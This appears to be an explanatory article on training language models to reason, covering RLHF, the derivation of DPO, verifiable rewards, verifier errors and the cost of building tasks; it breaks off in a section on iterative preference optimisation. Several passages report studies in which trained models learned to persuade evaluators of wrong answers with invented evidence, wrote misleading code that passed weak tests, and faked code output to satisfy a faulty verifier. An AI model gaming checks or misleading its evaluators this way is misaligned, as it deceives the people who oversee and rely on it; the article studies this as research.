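# Training language models to reason without human pairwise comparisons: automatic labels, verifiable rewards and their trade-offs with DPO

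## How human comparisons train a language model, and why reasoning strains them

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does little to make it answer questions helpfully or correctly, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable.

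Mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks often don't need a person to mark the answers. A program can check a final answer against a known solution, the answer the model reaches most often across its own samples can serve as the reference, or a second language model can compare or score answers. Labels from any of these sources can be used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, or in reinforcement learning, which learns from scores. The source of the labels and the training method are separate choices, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

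### From a person's choice to a trained model

The usual pipeline has three stages after the initial training on text. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial for engineers, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the model as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitates demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers from a human expert or a stronger model.

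In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator compares them and picks one. In an example from the tutorial, a student asks how to reply to a professor who wants an overdue assignment. The chosen answer suggests offering an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

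Developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number r(x, y). The link between such numbers and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If y_w is the chosen answer, with reward r_w, and y_l the rejected one, with reward r_l, the probability that an annotator prefers y_w is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

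Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the collected pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a person perceives the true worth of each answer plus a random error. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. This treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared scale. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, doubts that real preferences behave this way. They drift over time, depend on framing and can be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single number also has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length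 and taste at once.

The formula's second property, which matters more for reasoning, is that the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the data therefore determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss the same. A pair of wrong solutions, one slightly tidier, trains the reward model in the same way as a pair of right ones.

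In the third stage the reward model takes the annotator's place, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores from it. The objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard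 optimiser for this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, scores them and uses the scores to update the policy.

### Deriving DPO from the penalised objective

RLHF in this form requires keeping several networks in memory and sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on preference pairs can replace both the fitted reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the objective above and derive the best possible policy for a given reward.

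The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). Dividing the whole objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the bracket is one log-ratio, with π on top and π_ref·exp(r/β) underneath. The lower part is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward. These reweighted values do not sum to one, so they need a normalising term Z(x), their sum over all possible answers. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

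$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the optimal policy.

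For example, suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the formula, the optimal policy solves it 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% of the time with β = 0.5. The sum Z(x) is easy to compute here because there are only two kinds of outcome. For a general reward, it runs over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute, so the formula for π\* is of little direct use.

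Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is how much more probable the optimal policy makes it than the reference policy does. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ where π\* stood, and writing h(y) for the log-ratio of an answer, leaves a loss that a computer can evaluate on any pair:

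$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* of the same course that this takes four lines of code. The initial loss is a useful check on that code. Before the first update, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both ratios equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. The loss is then −log σ(0) = −log ½ = log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair and every β. A clearly different loss at step zero suggests that the two models are not the same.

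The gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer twice as probable as it was under the reference policy and the rejected answer half as probable. The loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert warns that in real runs the chosen answer's probability can fall while the gap widens. This is a drawback when the chosen answer is a correct proof and the rejected one a wrong proof, because training can make the correct proof less likely.

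The 2023 paper tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did as well as PPO or better on all three, but none was a reasoning task. Later studies measured the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning on reasoning.

### What "reward-free" means

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it still has a reward, in the form of the log-ratio above. The common description of DPO as "reward-free" can therefore be confusing. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO does require preference pairs.

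By contrast, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an explicit reward but needs neither pairs nor a learned reward model. A verifier, which is a program that decides whether an answer is correct, assigns the reward, usually 1 or 0. Some common RLVR algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compare each sampled answer's score with the average of its group, but no annotator has to say which of two answers is better. The term "reward-free" describes the training rule, not who supplied the labels.

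Some losses need even less structure than DPO. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), for instance, learns from single answers that carry a good or bad mark, such as a thumbs up or down. Any of the label sources can be made to fit any of the training rules:

| Label source | DPO (needs a pair) | Single-label loss (needs a verdict on one answer) | Reinforcement learning (needs a score for each sampled answer) |
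|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Annotator picks the better of two answers | User gives a thumbs up or down | Reward model, fitted to annotators' choices, scores new answers |
| Verifier | One answer passes the check, the other fails | Answer passes or fails | Outcome reward of 1 or 0 |
| The model itself | One answer matches the majority of samples, the other does not | Answer matches the majority or does not | Reward for matching the majority |
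| AI judge | Judge picks the better answer | Judge accepts or rejects the answer | Judge's score serves as the reward |

The columns also tend to differ in when the answers are generated. Training is offline when all the answers come from one round of sampling beforehand, as in the original form of DPO. It is online when the current policy generates new answers for every update, as in PPO, and semi-online when it does so every few updates. The DPO loss does not require old data, so a developer can sample new answers, label them and continue training, provided the labels arrive fast enough. People cannot judge a new batch every few seconds, which is one reason RLHF uses a reward model in their place.

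### The price of a human judgement

The cost of human labels is hard to document because most contracts are private. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early data while they refine the instructions. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in such demand that laboratories have to book them weeks ahead.

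*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent open dataset, shows how much labour human comparisons require. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared answers, with three to five people on each item. The 40,476 released items therefore represent at least 120,000 separate judgements. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science and mathematics items and work experience in software engineering for the code items. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

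Pay per judgement depends on how much checking the judgement requires. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $1.50 to $3 for a verdict on an answer about a long passage and $1 to $9 for a verdict on a short program, with more for correct verdicts. At those rates, 120,000 judgements would cost very roughly between $120,000 and $1.1 million. A large company could afford that, but it buys only one set of labels, and the labelled answers go out of date as the policy changes.

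### How far annotators agree

Measured agreement between people depends on what they are judging and how much the data is cleaned first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each item and discarding items on which even those three differed widely, so it reflects the consistency of the finished dataset better than how much people agree in general.

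Less filtered figures are lower. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators on 300 pairs of answers approached 80%, compared with the 60% to 75% the paper cites from earlier work. People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That sample is tiny, and the comparisons concerned how a chatbot uses what it remembers about a user, which is partly a matter of taste.

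Human evaluators agree only moderately even on mathematics and code, where there is a fact to find. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), three annotators with degrees and a background in mathematics rated tutoring dialogues on correct understanding, quality of reasoning and two other points. Their mean kappa was only 0.51 on the cleaner dialogues and 0.55 on the borderline ones. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts on the same programs, although a full test suite could settle each case.

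Random disagreement is tolerable because more labels average it out. A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise but more bias. This is plausible for matters of taste. On hard reasoning problems, however, human errors seem to favor whatever looks convincing, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove that bias.

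### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how this bias affects a model trained on it. They used ordinary RLHF with PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. The two tasks were answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and writing programs for algorithmic problems. Recruits then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the mistakes.

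Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the question-answering task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests evaluators had time to write.

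In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, in imitation of how their evaluators worked. The programming result therefore shows the danger of any weak check, human or automatic. In the appendix comparison, which bears most on the choice of label, they rewarded true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

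More recent work suggests that better models have not removed the difficulty. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They were right 53.8% of the time when they saw only the answer, hardly better than chance, and 60.4% of the time when they also saw the model's full reasoning.

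In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces helped people recognise correct answers but not catch wrong ones. With a trace, the share of correct answers that participants accepted rose from 61% to 76%, while the reported precision and recall imply that the share of wrong answers they accepted stayed at about 54%. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of correctness. Each condition had only 25 people, so small differences mean little. The study deliberately recruited people who could not solve the problems, which is also the position of an annotator whose model has become better at mathematics than the annotator is.

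People need feedback to improve such judgements through practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions on science, logic and probability with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the truth after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so the gap is not evidence that wrong answers are more convincing. Talking with an assistant differs from comparing two finished answers, but an annotator who never sees a verified solution also lacks feedback. A laboratory that has verified solutions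 to show its annotators could use them directly as labels.

### What comparisons convey that rules cannot

Human comparison still suits the cases people devised it for, where no single answer is right. Lambert's examples are which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Wang and colleagues mention the creativity, pace and plot of a story, none of which a program can easily check. A reader can recognise these qualities without being able to define them, and can often tell which answer is better before being able to write a good one. Relative judgements are also easier to give than scores on a fixed scale, as Pukdee and colleagues note, because the annotator does not have to decide what a seven out of ten means.

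Such qualities matter in reasoning tasks too. One correct proof can be much easier for a student to follow than another, and a program that passes every test may still be hard to maintain. Code annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had instructions to consider whether a snippet had enough comments and followed established style. A program would get the same test results with or without comments.

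## Checking final answers automatically

Many reasoning problems have known answers. A verifier checks only whether the model's answer matches the known one, not qualities such as clarity or tone. It is usually an ordinary program, so it gives the same answer the same score every time and can score new answers throughout training.

### From a written solution to a 1 or a 0

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 60 has and writes eight solutions. Since 60 = 2² × 3 × 5, a divisor can contain the factor 2 zero, one or two times, and the factors 3 and 5 at most once each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 divisors. Three of the model's solutions give 12, four give 14 and one gives 10.

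The verifier first extracts the final answer from the model's response. Developers usually tell the model to put the answer in a fixed place, which in mathematics is often inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. Without such a rule, a program might take the last number in the solution, and it would then extract 60 instead of 12 from "there are 12 divisors, counting 60 itself". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

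Next the verifier normalises the answer by removing characters that do not affect its meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs or a full stop. It then compares the result with the answer key. One of the four designs that Xin (2026) audits in *Where the Verifier Fails* tries three comparisons in turn. It checks whether the text is identical, then whether the numbers are equal within a small tolerance, and then uses a computer algebra system to check whether the two expressions are equal. The algebra step recognises x(x + 1) and x² + x as the same answer.

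The verifier finally returns a 1 or a 0. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, write the whole procedure as a function of the question x, the model's answer y and the reference answer y_ref:

$$\psi(x, y, y_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is equivalent to } y_{\mathrm{ref}} \text{ given } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The three solutions that end in 12 receive 1, and the other five receive 0. The program contains no mathematics about divisors. If the answer key wrongly listed 14, the four solutions that end in 14 would receive 1 and the three correct ones would receive 0. Using the model's most frequent answer as the key would have the same effect here, because that answer is 14.

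### What tests, proof checkers and instruction checks establish

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce. For example, a faulty program for counting the divisors of a whole number might multiply the number of different primes in it by its total number of prime factors. For 60, which has three different primes and four prime factors (2, 2, 3 and 5), this gives 3 × 4 = 12, which is correct. The program would pass a test suite with the inputs 6, 12 and 60, but for 30 it gives 9 when the correct count is 8. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, as long as the test itself is right, but passing every test shows only that the program works on the inputs tested.

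Developers can at least confirm that a correct solution changes the test results. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of tasks from real software projects, runs each project's tests before and after the known fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing and three runs give the same results. *UI-Mate* (2026) applies a similar rule to tasks on graphical interfaces, where the verifier must score the starting state 0 and a correctly finished state 1. These checks catch broken verifiers, but a verifier can pass them and still accept a plausible wrong solution.

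Such gaps matter even in prominent benchmarks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. About one in five of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and the best system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Stricter tests can also reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution, which the model never sees.

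Proof checkers offer a much stronger guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the accepted rules, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. That statement may still not match the original problem, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out. If a translator states the divisor problem over the integers and omits the word "positive", negative divisors also count, and the provable answer is 24. *Sage* (2026) translated 91 olympiad problems into Lean automatically, and the kernel confirmed that 70 of the translations were equivalent to human ones. The other 21 are unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong.

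The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how easily people confuse these guarantees. A critic noticed a trivially true condition inside the proof and concluded that it established only a trivial equation. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) argues that the final theorem has no hypotheses and that its statement is the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's mathematical library defines it. If the kernel is sound, the trivially true condition does not weaken the result. The remaining checks are whether the software worked properly and whether the library's definition is the intended one.

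Checks on explicit instructions are the easiest to write, but they show the least about whether an answer is correct. A program can count words, search for a forbidden term or confirm that a reply has the requested format. If a user asks for the number of divisors of 60 with an explanation of under 50 words, a 40-word argument for 14 passes the length check, even though the correct answer is 12.

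### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, such as "twelve" when the key has 12. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Correct answers reached by bad reasoning are harder to classify. For example, a solution might count a number's divisors by multiplying its number of distinct primes, three, by its total number of prime factors, four. The result, 12, is correct and earns the full reward, but the same method fails for 30. Gupta and Joshi count this as a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. If only the final answer matters, the verifier has made no mistake.

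When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on solutions from an open reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

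Many of these errors have mundane causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that preserve their meaning and tested four verifiers on them. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. For Math-Verify, a widely used checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in its default setting, and a single full stop could cause one. Another of the four accepts some wrong numbers because its tolerance is one part in 10,000. It rejects 13 when the correct answer is 12 but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Real models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are a better guide to where checkers fail than to how often they fail in training.

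Xu, Li and colleagues examined 226,000 real model answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They counted an answer as correct if two language models both judged it correct, and 38.5% met that test. A manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The paper's abstract overstates the problem by presenting 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses. The figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is compatible with the lower rates that Huang and colleagues found among correct answers.

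A language model can read "twelve" as 12, but it makes other errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In another study, a reward model for mathematics called AceMath-7B-RM was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying rules first and using a model to recheck only the answers the rules rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

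### How verifier errors affect training

Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and ρ₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 1 − ρ₋ and wrong ones an average of ρ₊. The difference is the signal available for learning:

$$J = (1-\rho_-) - \rho_+ = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

On MATH problems, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mainly slow learning when J is positive. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, it favours wrong answers.

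Experiments support this only in part. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on 500 MATH problems with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, when J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems.

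Real verifiers also make the same mistake repeatedly, and a model can learn to avoid or trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where exact checking is easy, and added specific faults to the verifier. When it rejected correct answers in one format, the models switched to another format, and learning was only delayed. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy with this fault ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because it changed as the models learned.

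Ordinary, unplanted errors have done less harm in several experiments. Huang and colleagues' combined verifier raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer. When they fine-tuned a verifier to be more accurate on a fixed set of answers, the gain shrank to 0.6 points because the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted. False negatives can also waste training effort, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every sampled answer receives the same score. Early in training, Xu, Li and colleagues' rule-based checker found no correct solution for 50% of prompts, when the true figure was 35%.

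For code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of short Python problems with training on stricter tests. About half of the reward given by the original tests but not by the stricter ones went to incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the two groups differed by 8.4 points in training reward but only 0.2 points in accuracy on new problems. The experiment used small models, including one with 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike in the experiment with planted faults, the false-positive rate did not grow during training.

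A wrong answer key can do more harm than random noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind an earlier claim that models learn almost as well from entirely incorrect keys, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the wrong keys scored about 9 points lower than one trained on clean keys, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The wrong keys were the same model's own earlier mistakes, like a key of 14 in the divisor example, so the reward reinforced errors the model was already inclined to make.

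### Learning only from failed checks

Unit tests and instruction checks have an asymmetry that a policy's training can take into account. A failure shows that an answer is wrong, but a pass shows only that the check found no fault. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability and measure it with two probabilities:

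$$q_{\mathrm{neg}} = P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{rejected}), \qquad q_{\mathrm{pos}} = P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted}).$$

In a one-sided check, q_neg is close to 1 and q_pos is well above 0. Suppose the eight solutions to the divisor problem also list the divisors they found, and the verifier has no answer key and can only check whether each listed number divides 60. The four solutions with 14 entries fail because they include numbers that don't divide 60, such as 8 and 24. The three complete lists pass, and so does the list of 10, which leaves out two divisors but contains no false ones. All four rejected solutions are wrong, so q_neg is 1. One of the four accepted solutions is also wrong, so q_pos is 0.25. GRPO would make all four accepted solutions more probable, including the wrong one.

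Xu, He and colleagues found much worse ratios in practice. Of the programs that passed the public tests for contest problems, between 20% and 67% were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model. Of the logic puzzle answers that passed format and domain checks, over 70% were wrong. The team also had models search for errors in their own answers to olympiad problems. About 96% to 97% of the rejections were right, but the models caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. For tests and puzzles, the paper sets q_neg to 1 by construction. This assumes the tests are correct, unlike the overly strict software tests described above.

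Rule-based checkers that use an answer key are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but many of their rejections are wrong. A method that learns only from rejections would therefore work poorly with them.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) lowers the probability of rejected answers and gives accepted ones no direct reward. The loss for a rejected answer is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta h(y)}\big),$$

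where h(y) is the log-ratio of policy to reference policy from the DPO loss. The downward push on the answer's log-probability is proportional to 2σ(βh). It equals 1 when the policy and the reference policy agree and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer that has become a tenth as probable as under the reference policy receives only 18% of the original push, so training does not keep suppressing it indefinitely.

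Probability taken from one answer has to go to others, and a rejection gives no hint of which. NOPO therefore scales the update by the share of the group that passed. If c of G sampled answers passed, the loss for the group is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{group}} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i=0}\ell(y_i).$$

In the divisor example, c/G is one half, so NOPO lowers the probability of the four wrong answers, which all gave 14, with a weight of one half. If all eight answers had been wrong, the weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

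The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics. The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. NOPO raised its average from 46.9% to 52.9% for the smaller model and from 44.9% to 52.1% for the larger one, while GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%. The ranking depends heavily on the number of attempts, as the smaller model's results on the programming benchmark CodeContests show:

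| Training method | 1 attempt (%) | 16 attempts (%) | 512 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| w-Reinforce | 22.39 | 47.63 | 63.60 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

GRPO is far better for a user who wants one answer. NOPO does better when the model can make many attempts, but then a person or program has to pick out the correct one, and NOPO is meant for cases without a complete verifier. w-Reinforce, an earlier method that weights rejected answers more heavily than accepted ones, achieves most of the same gain at 512 attempts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from emphasising rejected answers, and less from NOPO's particular loss.

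### The human work behind a verifiable task

With a verifier, people don't have to judge each answer, but they still have to prepare the task. They write questions with definite answers, work out the answer keys and write the tests. If the task involves using software, they also build the environment (the programs, files and tools that the model can act on).

Existing problem collections save some of this work. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on nearly 92,000 verifiable prompts from a public dataset covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. However, public answers can need many corrections. Zhu and Kang took 600 items from a popular dataset of database questions, with one researcher proposing corrections and another checking them, and had to correct 372 (62%). Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5% to 12% less accurate.

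New tasks are expensive. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task. A realistic copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Simpler website copies often cost about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Specialists outside mathematics and programming can also be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

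A verifiable task costs far more than the few dollars that Wen and colleagues paid for each human verdict, but it can be used to score any number of answers, including those of later models. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so buying poor tasks to save money wastes more than it saves.

Language models can now generate many tasks themselves. *AutoGym* (2026) puts the cost of a machine-made task at $2 to $5 with a mid-priced model, compared with an estimated $500 to $1,000 for one written by an expert. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced environments for 1,118 tasks at a total cost of about $302, although about 17% of them failed the system's own check. Inexpensive tasks can still be flawed. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which builds software tasks automatically on a very large scale, still found ambiguous descriptions and tests that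 did not match the descriptions.

Human-made collections have similar faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a model trained in 147 environments, reports problems with nearly all of the open-source ones, including incomplete instructions and missing solutions. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers revised and re-audited tasks until about 700 of 731 passed. The remaining 30 or so could not be made to pass by editing the tasks alone. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is especially hard, but finding them is not.

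## Turning checked answers into training pairs for DPO

Once a task has a working verifier, making preference pairs takes no further human judgement. A developer samples several answers to each question, checks them and pairs those that pass with those that fail. The DPO loss is the same as for pairs chosen by people.

### From checked answers to pairs

In the divisor example, three of the eight solutions end in the correct answer, 12, and five do not. Matching every correct solution with every wrong one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The rejected answer is 14 in twelve of them and 10 in the other three. In general, c correct answers among G samples give c(G − c) pairs. The number of pairs is largest when half the samples are correct, and zero when all or none are.

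Many problems can yield no pairs. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples have a 66% chance of yielding no pair, and even 30 samples have a 21% chance. The chances are the same for a problem it solves 95% of the time. Training therefore draws mostly on problems that the current model sometimes solves, and these change as the model improves.

For this reason, developers usually work in rounds, each time drawing new samples from the latest model, whose mistakes have changed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that in earlier work, collecting new pairs in each round gave much stronger results than DPO on one fixed set.

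The procedure works wherever an automatic check exists. In *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues applied it to mathematics and to code, which they checked by running the programs. They also chose pairs according to how well the model had already learned each problem.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Early versions of iterative DPO improved general instruction following but did little for reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got much larger gains by pairing solutions based on whether their final answers were correct and adding a term to the loss. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat, a model far weaker than current ones. Besides MATH, they used GSM8K, which has about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training, and ARC, a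 set of multiple-choice science questions.

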